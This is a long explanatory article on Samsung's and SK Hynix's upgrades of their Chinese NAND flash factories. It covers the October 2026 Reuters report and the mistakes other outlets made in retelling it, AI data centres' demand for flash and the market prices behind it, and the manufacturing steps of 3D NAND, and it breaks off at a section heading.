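# Samsung's and SK Hynix's upgrades of their memory chip factories in China

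## What was reported in October 2026, and was it about RAM?

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are the two largest makers of memory chips, which hold a computer's data. Together they make about two-thirds of the world's supply, according to *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026), an Associated Press report. Much of that supply comes from China, where Samsung makes chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes them in Dalian and Wuxi. Both companies need permission to install American-made machinery in these factories from the US government, which began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022.

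On 21 October 2026, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading factories in China to make more advanced chips. Four unnamed people with knowledge of the plans attributed the upgrades to demand from AI data centres and competition from fast-growing Chinese chipmakers. Both companies confirmed to Reuters that upgrades were under way and that they were consulting Washington about them, but neither disclosed its production plans.

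The report was about NAND flash, not RAM. NAND flash is the kind of memory that stores files in a phone or a data centre. Some outlets that repeated the story blurred this distinction or named the wrong Chinese competitor, so someone who read only a headline could easily have misunderstood what the two companies were doing.

### What Reuters had, and from whom

The number of sources behind the report varies from detail to detail, as shown in 金融界's *传三星、SK海力士寻求升级中国工厂* (2026), a long account on a Chinese finance portal that kept the attributions. Three people told Reuters that SK Hynix wants its Dalian factory to make flash chips with 240 or more layers of memory cells. Two said Samsung now makes chips with about 200 layers in Xi'an. Only one of those two gave the details that other outlets quoted most, which were the internal code name "Monami", the goal of 286 layers, and a schedule that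 starts at 5,000 silicon discs a month in December 2026. Similarly, only one person said that SK Hynix already has permission to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian.

The companies' statements are consistent with these details but don't confirm them. Samsung told Reuters that its upgrade complied with US export rules, served customers including American ones, and added no capacity. SK Hynix said it was installing equipment in Dalian in coordination with the US government, according to *Reuters* (2026), an account in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Both companies have acknowledged the upgrades, so their existence is about as certain as such news gets. Samsung's timetable is less well supported, at least as Reuters reported it in October.

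Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had licensed. It asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences. BIS did not answer directly and repeated its 2025 position that it intended to license the factories' continued operation, but not larger capacity or better technology. The October report did not resolve the contradiction between this policy and the two companies' confirmation of upgrades in consultation with the US government.

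The trade press had already reported the outline. In March, TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, summarised a report in the Korean newspaper ETNews that Samsung had finished the first phase of its changeover in Xi'an and was preparing the second of its two plants there for 286-layer chips. In late August, Wang (2026) reported in the trade publication DigiTimes that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027. The Reuters report added statements from the companies and a month-by-month target for Samsung.

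### Two kinds of memory

Almost all the memory in a modern computer is either DRAM or NAND flash. DRAM is the fast working memory a processor uses while running a program. Each cell holds a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh the charge many times a second, and the contents disappear when the power goes off. When people say a laptop has 16 gigabytes of RAM, they mean DRAM.

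NAND flash keeps its contents without power because its cells trap charge behind an insulator, where it can stay for years. Flash is much slower than DRAM but much cheaper for the same amount of data, so phones use it to store photographs and apps, and computers use it in solid-state drives, which have largely replaced hard disks.

AI data centres buy large amounts of both DRAM and flash, which is probably one reason the two get confused. The DRAM that gets most of the attention is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The flash goes mostly into enterprise SSDs, solid-state drives built for data centre servers, which store things like training data and the models themselves. *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the research firm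 Counterpoint as finding that enterprise SSDs took 48% of all flash shipped in the second quarter of 2026, measured by storage capacity. A phrase like "memory chips for AI" can therefore refer to either DRAM or flash. The upgrades that Reuters described concern flash.

A chip factory is called a fab. It makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry hundreds of chips, and machines cut the chips apart at the end of the process. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers processed per month. The total amount of storage the fab produces is called bit output.

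The two can change separately because of how flash chips have developed. Manufacturers used to fit more data onto a chip by shrinking the cells, which sat side by side. For more than a decade they have mainly stacked the cells in levels instead, and the layer count is the number of levels. Samsung's sixth generation of flash, V6, has 128 layers, its eighth, V8, has 236, and its ninth, V9, has 286. (The "about 200 layers" in the Reuters report presumably refers to V8, which TrendForce had described in March as already in mass production in Xi'an.) Adding layers fits more storage on the same area of silicon and usually lowers the cost per unit of data.

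V9 has about 21% more layers than V8 but 50% more storage capacity, according to a November article on the Chinese portal ifeng, 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026). The rest of the gain presumably comes from packing the cells more closely within each layer. If the 50% holds for each unit of silicon area and the share of faulty chips stays the same, a production line that handles 10,000 wafers a month will still handle 10,000 after changing from V8 to V9, but it will produce 50% more storage. The industry calls this kind of refit a conversion. It allows Samsung to say that it is adding no capacity, measured in wafers, while also saying that it is meeting growing demand, measured in bits.

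### How the story changed in the retelling

The web address of the Reuters article contains the words "more advanced chips" but does not name a kind of memory. Anyone rewriting the story had to get the kind of memory from the article's text, and some got it wrong.

The popular computer hardware site Tom's Hardware made the most visible slip in English on the same day. The headline of its article *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories* also mentions "advanced RAM chips" and a fight against "the threat from CXMT and co." The first sentence of the article describes Samsung and SK Hynix as the two biggest makers of NAND flash. The second gives CXMT as an example of the Chinese competition, and the third moves to the "AI RAM market". The headline and the first sentence cannot both be right, but most readers don't know the difference between RAM and NAND flash well enough to notice.

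CXMT, or ChangXin Memory Technologies, competes with both Korean companies, but mainly in DRAM. China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026) described it in July as China's largest DRAM manufacturer. The same article identified Yangtze Memory Technologies, or YMTC, as the only Chinese company able to make modern stacked flash from start to finish. Reuters named YMTC, as did reports in other languages. *Samsung e SK Hynix modernizam fábricas na China* (2026), from the Brazilian site Jornal 24 Horas, mentions YMTC in its opening sentence. The Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, names it as the company catching up, and the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 put it in the headline of *三星SK海力士擬升級在華晶片廠 迎戰長江儲存*.

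Chinese-language coverage also confused the two Chinese firms. Early in the afternoon of 21 October, the technology desk of ifeng published an accurate summary, 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). It included an estimate from the research firm Omdia that YMTC had overtaken Samsung in the Chinese flash market in the second quarter of 2026, with a share of 38.5%. Eight hours later, a different desk at the same portal published 凤凰网's *三星和SK海力士推进中国工厂NAND升级，计划生产286层芯片* (2026), which attributed the 38.5% share to CXMT and dated it a year earlier, to the second quarter of 2025. In one place, the article puts YMTC's English abbreviation in brackets after CXMT's Chinese name. The companies are easy to confuse in Chinese because their names, 长鑫存储 (CXMT) and 长江存储 (YMTC), differ by one character. When the second desk covered the subject again in November, it attributed the share to YMTC.

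That evening article also gave Samsung's December target as 5,000 chips a month, while the other accounts gave 5,000 wafers. Each wafer holds hundreds of chips, so the error understates the target several hundredfold. The article called the project secret, although Samsung had confirmed on the record that an upgrade was in progress.

Kommersant's version also differs in saying that analysts told Reuters the upgrades are a response to competitors from the United States and Taiwan as well as China. The Chinese, Korean and Brazilian accounts mention only Chinese competitors, and the simplest explanation is that the other countries were added by mistake during rewriting.

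Five of the accounts, from two Chinese portals and outlets in Hong Kong, South Korea and Brazil, agree that the product is NAND flash, the factories are in Xi'an and Dalian, and the competitor gaining ground is YMTC. All five draw on the same Reuters text, so Reuters very likely wrote this.

Two points soften the verdict on the Tom's Hardware headline a little. First, SK Hynix has been upgrading a DRAM factory in China. TrendForce, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, described investments that moved the Wuxi plant from 1z DRAM to the next generation, 1a. An article about Korean companies making better RAM in China, with CXMT as a natural rival, could have been accurate, but Reuters reported a different story. Second, the two Chinese companies may be starting to make the same products. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a technology blog post,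 claimed in May that each was now building capacity in both DRAM and flash. A blog post is weak evidence for such a large claim, but it is reason enough not to say flatly that CXMT makes only DRAM. Neither point changes which company is taking flash customers from Samsung and SK Hynix in China.

### How much the three factories matter to their owners

How much is at stake in the upgrades depends on how much of each company's output comes from China, and the published figures conflict.

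Reports usually put Xi'an's share of Samsung's flash output at 40%, as Reuters did, but the figure is old. When the United States introduced its export controls in 2022, Tom's Hardware's *US curbs against Chinese chip sector might hit Samsung and SK Hynix* cited the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for a share of some 40%. The Korean business news service KED Global wrote "nearly 40%" in 2023, and TrendForce more recently relayed about 40% from the Korean weekly Sisa Journal. TrendForce's own estimate, published in March 2026, is lower, with China making roughly 30 to 35% of Samsung's flash in 2025 (TrendForce, 2026). Xi'an is where Samsung makes flash in China.

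The lower range has better support. It comes from a named firm that tracks production and refers to a stated year, while the 40% figure has been repeated in articles for four years with hardly any change. Retellings of the Reuters report also differ on where the 40% came from. 金融界 credits it to two of the unnamed people. The technology desk of 凤凰网 credits those two only with the current layer count and gives the 40% as background, in which case it may just be the old figure. A separate Korean estimate also points to the lower range. 凤凰网 reported in November that BusinessKorea expects Samsung's Chinese plants to have about a third of the company's worldwide flash capacity once the present work is complete. The share may also have fallen over time. Samsung largely held back from major investment in Xi'an between 2020 and 2023, according to the Seoul Economic Daily, which TrendForce cited alongside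 its estimate.

Some of the disagreement could come from whether output is counted in wafers or bits. Wafers of older chips hold fewer bits, and Samsung's Xi'an lines have used older technology than its Korean ones, so Xi'an's share of the company's output would be larger in wafers than in bits.

The gap is wider for Dalian. The November article gives a TrendForce estimate that Chinese production accounts for 40 to 45% of SK Hynix's flash, and Dalian is the company's only flash factory in China. Another published figure is about 20%. The higher range is more trustworthy because it is recent and comes from a named research firm. It is also plausible given the factory's history. SK Hynix acquired Dalian in 2021 when it bought the flash business of the American chipmaker Intel, and the plant remains the only source of flash chips for that business, now a subsidiary called Solidigm. Still, the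 estimate is second-hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Wuxi makes DRAM, so its share is measured against SK Hynix's total DRAM output. In 2022 Nikkei put that share at around 40%, and in 2023 KED Global put it at about 48%. Both figures predate the current boom in AI memory and may no longer be close to the current share.

| Factory | Product | Origin | Share of the owner's output | Source of the share |
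| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND flash | Built by Samsung; second plant opened in 2020 | 30–35% of NAND in 2025 (better supported) | TrendForce, March 2026 |
| | | | About 40% of NAND | Reuters, October 2026, as relayed by 金融界 |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND flash | Acquired in 2021 with Intel's flash business | 40–45% of NAND (better supported) | TrendForce, as relayed by 凤凰网, November 2026 |
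| | | | About 20% of NAND | Older figure still in circulation |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | Built by Hynix before it joined the SK group | About 48% of DRAM | KED Global, 2023 |
| | | | About 40% of DRAM | Nikkei, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, 2022 |

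## Why does AI need so much flash memory, and why refit old factories to supply it?

AI processors work from attached memory that is very fast but expensive, and small compared with the data passing through it. Data that a processor doesn't need right now has to go somewhere cheaper. If the processor may need it again within seconds, the data usually goes to flash, because hard disks are too slow.

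### What AI data centres keep on flash

Storing AI models accounts for little of the demand for flash memory. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a server loads them from a drive when it starts up or switches models. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), so one 30-terabyte drive could hold about 200 such models.

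Training takes more space because engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume a run. A large run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and one failure can stop it. A common set-up stores about 14 bytes per weight: a 2-byte working copy, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment. A checkpoint of the same 70-billion-weight model therefore takes about 1 terabyte, and a run saves many of them. Processors may sit idle while a checkpoint is being saved, so fast drives are worth their price.

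Many AI services also look things up before they answer. The software splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list has 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes each, the lists for a billion passages take up about 4 terabytes, in addition to the text. Holding all of that in DRAM is expensive, and hard disks are too slow because each search reads from many scattered locations.

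The last big use is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model can continue a long text without reprocessing it from the start. TrendForce attributes most of the flash market's growth in the third quarter of 2026 to this cache and document retrieval, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026). Both uses grow with the use of AI agents, which take many steps and repeatedly reuse earlier material.

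### How large the key-value cache gets

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes one token at a time, and it uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To do this, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how much the token matters to what the model is writing now, and the value carries the information the model takes from it. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software saves them.

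The size of the cache follows from the dimensions of the model. Take one with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer (a head is a part of the layer that does its own looking back), 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has these dimensions. Each token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes.

The first 2 accounts for each token having both a key and a value. A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 33 GB. Five conversations of that length take up more memory than the model's weights. Many newer models use designs that shrink the cache, so this example is not an average.

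While the model is generating text, the cache has to be in the processor's own memory, because the model reads the whole cache again for every token. The high-bandwidth memory on a recent AI processor can deliver around 8 terabytes a second, enough to read the 33 GB cache in about 4 milliseconds. An SSD with a PCIe 6.0 connection, the newest kind on the market, can deliver at most about 32 GB a second over the usual four lanes. Reading the cache from one such SSD would take at least a second, so the model would produce less than one token a second.

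Operators therefore move a cache to the server's ordinary DRAM or to SSDs when a conversation pauses, for instance while a user reads an answer or an agent waits for a program to finish. Caches normally go to DRAM first, and SSDs hold those that don't fit there or have to wait longer. When the conversation resumes, the system copies the cache back. Copying it from a single SSD delays the next word by a second or more, and spreading it across several drives shortens the delay.

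The alternative is to delete the cache and compute it again. For the example model, passing 100,000 tokens through the weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations (two per weight per token), and comparing the tokens with one another takes nearly as many again. A processor that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost half a minute for both. Fetching the cache from a drive is much faster and leaves the processor free for other customers. Storing the cache also avoids repeating the work when many users ask about the same long document.

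Caching wears drives out because flash cells survive only a limited number of rewrites. That is one reason data centres buy two grades of flash. TLC stores three bits in each cell and is faster and more durable, while QLC stores four and is cheaper for the same capacity. TrendForce reports strong demand for both.

*Samsung, SK Hynix eye AI inference boom* (Fan, 2026, DigiTimes) reports that both companies are developing new SSDs that make it easier to reuse AI results. Samsung's newest data centre drive, the PM1763, uses V9, the generation of flash that the company is introducing in Xi'an. The drive went into mass production in July, according to 凤凰网's November article on the Xi'an plans, *韩媒：存储双雄升级中国工厂，对手份额已近四成* (2026). Samsung advertises that the drive can transfer a large language model in about 1.4 seconds. If that figure is for one drive with four lanes, the model can't be larger than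 about 45 GB, a third of the size of the one in the example.

### How much flash AI is buying, and from whom

TrendForce expects demand for NAND flash in enterprise SSDs to grow by 84% in 2026 and another 55% in 2027, 凤凰网 reports. Enterprise SSDs' share of all NAND demand would rise from 45% to 57%. In 2027, demand would fall by 12% for PC drives and by 1% for mobile devices.

If enterprise demand rises by 55% and its share of the market goes from 45% to 57%, total demand for flash rises by about 22%. Demand outside data centres falls by about 4%, so data centres would account for all of the growth.

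The 55% figure may already be too high. On 19 November, Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reported TrendForce's finding that Chinese cloud companies had cut their 2027 orders for enterprise SSDs by more than American companies had increased theirs. The Chinese companies can't get enough AI processors, already hold large stocks of drives, and are in a price war over AI services. 凤凰网 published the 55% figure six days later without saying when TrendForce had calculated it.

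In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) made an even more dramatic forecast, which deserves more doubt. It projected that capital spending by the major cloud companies would rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash together would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with a construction boom, and the forecast predates the Chinese cuts. Still, it shows how expensive memory had become by the summer.

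The actual sales figures are firmer. According to TrendForce's ranking, reported by 권 (2026) in *AI발 기업용 SSD 매출 48%↑…삼성전자·SK하이닉스 1·2위*, the five largest suppliers sold $55.7 billion of enterprise SSDs in the third quarter of 2026, 48% more than in the second.

| Supplier | Enterprise SSD revenue, Q3 2026 | Change from Q2 | Share in Q2 | Share in Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | $19.2 billion | +34% | 35.1% | 31.9% |
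| SK Hynix, with Solidigm | $13.5 billion | +56% | 21.1% | 22.4% |
| Micron (US) | $11.6 billion | +66% | 17.1% | 19.3% |
| Kioxia (Japan) | $6.6 billion | +42% | – | 11% |
| SanDisk (US) | $4.8 billion | +61% | – | 8% |

Samsung's lead over SK Hynix shrank from 14 percentage points to less than 10 in one quarter. This loss makes a quick supply of better flash more valuable, but it can't have been the original reason for the Xi'an conversion, which Samsung had been preparing since at least March.

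Enterprise drives now bring in most of Samsung's flash revenue. That revenue was $28 billion for the quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. If TrendForce counts revenue the same way in both rankings, enterprise drives accounted for more than two-thirds of it.

Customers have also ordered memory years ahead. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*, relayed a report that Samsung has orders for most of its memory capacity until 2029. That figure includes both DRAM and flash, and DRAM is scarcer, so it probably overstates how much flash Samsung has sold in advance. For flash alone, 박 cites TrendForce's finding that most suppliers have committed half of their 2027 capacity under long-term contracts. Lilly (2026), in *Cheaper SSDs Could Return in 2027*, noted that Micron has sold 75% of its 2027 supply, but this figure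 also seems to cover memory in general.

An analyst quoted by Global Times said such contracts fix volumes and priority, which isn't the same as fixing a price. There is some evidence that the volumes hold. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that when Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM this autumn, they cut the part outside their long-term contracts. A factory with half its output under contract still has to sell the other half at the market price.

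### Falling prices and the claim of a general shortage

Large customers negotiate contract prices for flash with the manufacturers, usually every quarter. Distributors and smaller buyers trade at spot prices, which change daily and tend to change direction before contract prices do.

General-purpose flash probably became about 30% cheaper in October and November 2026, rather than in the third quarter, as is widely reported. 凤凰网 gives the third-quarter date, attributing the figure to Bank of America and applying it to 512-gigabit (64 GB) chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *Zuhan a NAND flash memóriák ára a piacon* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Bank of America note from 13 November, describes a 32% drop in the same chip's spot price, to $14.30, in a passage about the previous month. TrendForce also wrote in November that spot prices had recently fallen by more than 20%.

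The average price of flash rose by roughly 16% in the third quarter, with double-digit increases at every major supplier, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026), an analysis from the research firm Counterpoint. Contract prices for enterprise SSDs rose by nearly 20%. One chip's spot price could still have dropped during those months, but there was no general fall of 30%.

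Cloud companies kept buying flash memory while demand from phone and PC makers fell. Smartphone shipments in the third quarter were 20% lower than a year earlier and PC shipments 22.5% lower, according to the Hungarian account. Expensive memory is partly responsible for the weaker demand, because it raises device prices and leads brands to put less storage in each device. According to the summary of *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper* (Ferreira, 2026), manufacturers can't simply send unsold phone flash to data centres, since the two markets increasingly need different products.

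By late November the memory shortage was no longer general, though Global Times still described the shortages as the worst in more than a decade. DRAM was short, and TrendForce expects it to remain so through 2027. Flash for data centres had been tight for most of the year, but flash for phones and PCs was in surplus. Samsung forecasts that memory as a whole will stay short until 2028, but it benefits when customers believe this.

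Data centre flash may not escape for long either. TrendForce's forecasts have moved quickly:

- In July it expected flash supply to loosen in the second half of 2027, as reported in 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026).
- In November it expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and prices in all product categories to fall from the second quarter.
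- On 1 December it predicted a total drop of 20–25% in the average price between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026).

Bank of America is more optimistic about enterprise drives. According to 凤凰网, the bank expects their prices to keep rising in early 2027, but according to the Hungarian account, it expects them to stay level.

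TrendForce's own numbers make a surplus plausible. It expects the industry to produce 25–30% more bits of flash in 2027, while its demand forecasts imply growth of about 22%, before any allowance for the Chinese cuts. That gap is small, but small gaps move memory prices sharply because idle factories are expensive.

If flash prices fell by a quarter, they would still be more than three times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. Counterpoint found that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up about 400% on a year earlier, while bits shipped rose only 14%, so the average price per bit more than quadrupled. For Samsung and SK Hynix, 2027 still looks very profitable, even with falling prices.

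### Why convert instead of building

The usual explanation for refitting old factories is speed. A new wafer plant takes three to five years to build, while a company can convert an existing line and get extra output within a year, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Conversion is faster because the building, clean room and trained staff are already in place, and engineers mainly have to replace or add machines. The newspaper also argues that China is practically the only choice for companies in a hurry, but existing factories anywhere have the same time advantage.

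By contrast, the new factories that Samsung and SK Hynix announced in South Korea in June 2026 would cost an average of about $130 billion each. Kim reported that the companies plan to spend 800 trillion won ($518 billion) on four fabs in the country's southwest, two each. They gave no completion date. Samsung had chosen the city of Gwangju but apparently not a site, and one of the proposed sites was a military air base that has yet to move. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the company's main cluster near Seoul had taken nine years to establish. If construction had started on the day of the announcement and followed a three-to-five-year schedule, the first chips would arrive between 2029 and 2031. Kim didn't report how much of the new space is for flash.

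Samsung is also converting a factory in Korea, but from flash to DRAM. By the end of July, it had shut an older flash factory at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, moved the equipment out and begun expanding DRAM production at the site, according to *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026). The article forecasts that Samsung's general-purpose DRAM capacity will rise by about 15% by the end of 2026.

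This makes sense because DRAM brings in more money than flash. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM revenue will grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, and flash revenue by 29%, to $419 billion. The most advanced DRAM also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers are not allowed to ship to China, while flash does not. Samsung therefore gains more by using its Korean floor space for DRAM, which makes Xi'an the natural place to produce more flash. I think this explains the choice of China better than speed alone does.

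The price gap between enterprise and consumer drives strengthens the case for refitting. Flash from the older V6 lines suits cheaper consumer products better than the newest data centre drives. Converting those lines moves wafers from a market with a surplus to one where customers sign contracts years ahead. According to the analyst in Global Times, a 1-terabyte enterprise drive costs around 2,500 yuan ($375) and a consumer one less than 1,000. Not all of the difference is profit, because enterprise drives have costlier electronics and need more demanding testing. But according to Counterpoint, SK Hynix's average price rose by more than 20% in the third quarter, even though it shipped about as many bits as in the second, because more of its sales were enterprise drives.

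However, Samsung aims to finish the current round of work in Xi'an in November 2027, a year in which TrendForce expects prices to fall by up to a quarter. TrendForce's forecast is partly due to conversions, since manufacturers everywhere are moving to more layers at once. Converting lowers each company's cost per bit but adds to the overall surplus. Holding back would do little to help Samsung, because it would then be selling older flash that costs more to make in the same falling market.

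## How does an existing factory start making chips with more layers?

A conversion changes a factory's recipe, the sequence of hundreds of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. The new machinery this requires depends on how flash makers build the layers. They lay down blank films for a whole pile of layers, etch holes through the pile, and form all the cells in each hole together. Extra layers therefore add much less work than they would if each layer were built separately, but most of the added work falls on a few kinds of machine.

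### From blank films to working cells

A flash cell is a transistor, a switch in which the voltage on one part (the gate) controls whether current flows through another (the channel). In Samsung's design, a thin film of silicon nitride sits between the gate and the channel. A positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the nitride, which traps them. The trapped electrons make the transistor harder to switch on, so the chip can read the cell by applying a voltage and checking whether current flows, according to *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology*, an explainer from the Belgian research centre imec.

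In a 3D chip, the channel is an upright tube that runs through a stack of horizontal metal sheets. These sheets are the gates, also called word lines. Each place where a tube crosses a sheet is one cell, so a tube through 128 sheets has 128 cells. A 512-gigabit chip with 128 layers and three bits per cell needs about 1.3 billion tubes.

To make this structure, machines first coat the wafer with alternating films of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. Each pair of films becomes one layer and is about 40 nanometres (nm) thick in current products. A chip with 286 layers needs at least 572 films, so the deposition machines take much longer on each wafer than they do at 128 layers. The films also have to be very clean and even. According to Semiconductor Digest's *3D-NAND deposition and etch integration*, a defect in one film reappears, magnified, in the films above it, and stress in the films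 adds up until it warps the wafer. Manufacturers can counter the warping with another film on the back of the wafer.

The next step, etching the holes for the tubes, is the hardest. A plasma etcher bombards the wafer with ions and reactive gas fragments called radicals, while a carbon mask protects the areas between the holes. For 128 layers, a hole is about 100 nm wide and 5 to 6 micrometres deep, according to Semiconductor Digest. Its depth is therefore roughly 50 to 60 times its width.

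Deeper holes are harder to etch because fewer of the gas's reactive particles, called radicals, reach the bottom. When a hole is about 100 times as deep as it is wide, only around 1% get there, according to *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026). The etching slows down and the hole tends to narrow into a cone. An executive at the toolmaker Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering in *Cryogenic Etch* that a hole 10 micrometres deep may deviate from its intended profile by only 10 nm. A deeper etch also needs a thicker mask, which adds to the hole's depth.

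Machines then line each hole with an insulating oxide, the nitride that stores the charge, a second oxide thin enough for electrons to pass through, and the silicon channel. The films have to be almost as even at the bottom of the hole as at the top. In the finished chip, the current that reads one cell has to pass through all the others along the channel, so it gets weaker as manufacturers add layers.

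Engineers add the metal sheets last. They cut long slits through the pile and let in a liquid etchant, which dissolves the original nitride films. Another machine then fills the narrow gaps between the oxide films with metal, usually tungsten. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Digs Deep To Produce Next-Generation 3D NAND* lists the typical faults, including empty pockets in the tungsten and unwanted metal bridges. Thinner layers save height, but *3D NAND*, by the toolmaker Applied Materials, notes that they make it harder to remove the nitride and get the metal in.

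Thin tungsten also has a high electrical resistance, which slows the chip. Samsung therefore introduced molybdenum with V9, its 286-layer generation. According to TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026), molybdenum conducts better in very thin lines, but its source compounds are solid at room temperature, so the factory needs equipment that heats them and delivers the vapour steadily. Machines that deposit tungsten from gas can't simply be switched to molybdenum.

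### Two decks instead of one

Manufacturers avoid drilling ever deeper holes by building the pile in two or more parts, called decks. They make one deck, build the next on top, and line up the holes so the tubes run through both. Making more than 150 to 200 layers in a single deck is difficult, according to AnandTech's *Samsung Starts Mass Production of 9th Generation V-NAND*.

This matters for Xi'an's older lines because each deck of Samsung's V9 is about as tall as the single deck of its 128-layer V6. Tan (2023), in *Latest 3D NAND Products from YMTC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron*, examined finished chips for the analysis firm TechInsights and found that V6 has one deck. Its layers are 44 nm thick, so the deck is 5.6 micrometres tall. V9 has two decks, which would be about 143 layers each. At 40 nm a layer, each V9 deck is about 5.7 micrometres tall.

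The holes in each V9 deck are therefore hardly deeper than the V6 holes. But every wafer needs two sets, so the line needs about twice the hole-etching capacity to process the same number of wafers.

This is expensive because etching is slow, so a production line needs many chambers. TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* reports that the Japanese toolmaker has developed a process that etches a hole 10 micrometres deep in 33 minutes. If a chamber handles one wafer at a time, it could etch at most about 1,300 wafers a month at that speed. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month would need eight chambers if each wafer had one such etch and sixteen if it had two, before allowing for maintenance or for etching the slits. These numbers are only a rough guide, because V9's holes are shallower than 10 micrometres and older etchers are slower.

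Samsung plans to buy more etchers. *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地* (赵) relays an August 2026 ZDNet Korea report that an additional investment in Xi'an will go mainly towards etching equipment. The article attributes the purchase to the depth of the holes, but the second deck is probably at least as important a reason.

The newest etchers are cryogenic, meaning they cool the wafer to below 0°C. The cold helps reactive gas collect where the etching takes place. Lam says its version is 2.5 times as fast as conventional etching. Samsung expects to use cryogenic etching for V10, its coming generation with more than 400 layers, so a V9 line may not need it.

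### Wiring and control circuits

Each word line needs its own electrical contact. Manufacturers usually cut the edge of the pile into a staircase, so that every layer has an exposed step, and etch a contact hole down to each step. The holes all have different depths, and one etch can usually handle about ten depths, according to *3D-NAND Flash and Its Manufacturing Process*, a textbook chapter. A 32-layer chip therefore needs four rounds of masking and etching, and at that rate 286 layers would need about thirty rounds. To address this, Samsung uses a new contact in V9 that passes through the layers, which TechInsights' *3D NAND* considers a key feature of the generation.

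The bit lines, the fine wires that carry data out of the tubes, run above the cells. The textbook process forms them by electroplating copper into narrow trenches. This is probably one purpose of the new plating line that Samsung is building in an empty clean room in Xi'an, according to 凤凰网.

The chip also needs control circuits that supply voltages and read the cells. In V6 they sit beside the cells and take up valuable space. *Flexible In-NAND Cryptographic Processing for Secure Flash Storage* (2025) puts their share of the chip's area at 20–24%, based on 512-gigabit-class chips from three large manufacturers. Samsung moved the circuits under the cells in its 176-layer V7, and V8 and V9 keep that arrangement.

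Converting from V6 to V9 therefore means making the control circuits first, then building all the memory layers on top without damaging the circuits. The risk of damage rises with the number of layers. KED Global reported in 2024 that stacking 300 or more layers had often damaged the circuits below. For V10, Samsung plans to make the cells and circuits on separate wafers and bond them together, as YMTC already does.

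### Why lithography matters less than in DRAM

Lithography machines project the patterns that determine where other machines etch. DRAM makers depend heavily on lithography machines because DRAM cells sit side by side in a single layer, so fitting in more cells requires finer patterns.

In 3D flash, one printed pattern of holes serves every layer in a deck. Deposition sets the thickness of the cells, and etching carries the pattern down through the deck. The printed features can therefore be much larger than those on a flat chip of the same density. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) gives a manufacturing scale of 30–50 nm for early 3D flash, against 10–15 nm for the last flat chips.

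Tan's measurements suggest that this has changed little since. The bit lines are among the finest patterns on the chip, and Samsung spaced them 38 nm apart at both 128 and 176 layers. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can produce lines that close together by printing a coarser pattern and doubling it, so Samsung can add layers without EUV. It still needs accurate lithography, because the holes in two decks have to line up, which is harder on a warped wafer. But most of the new spending in a conversion goes to deposition and etching.

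### Charge trap and floating gate

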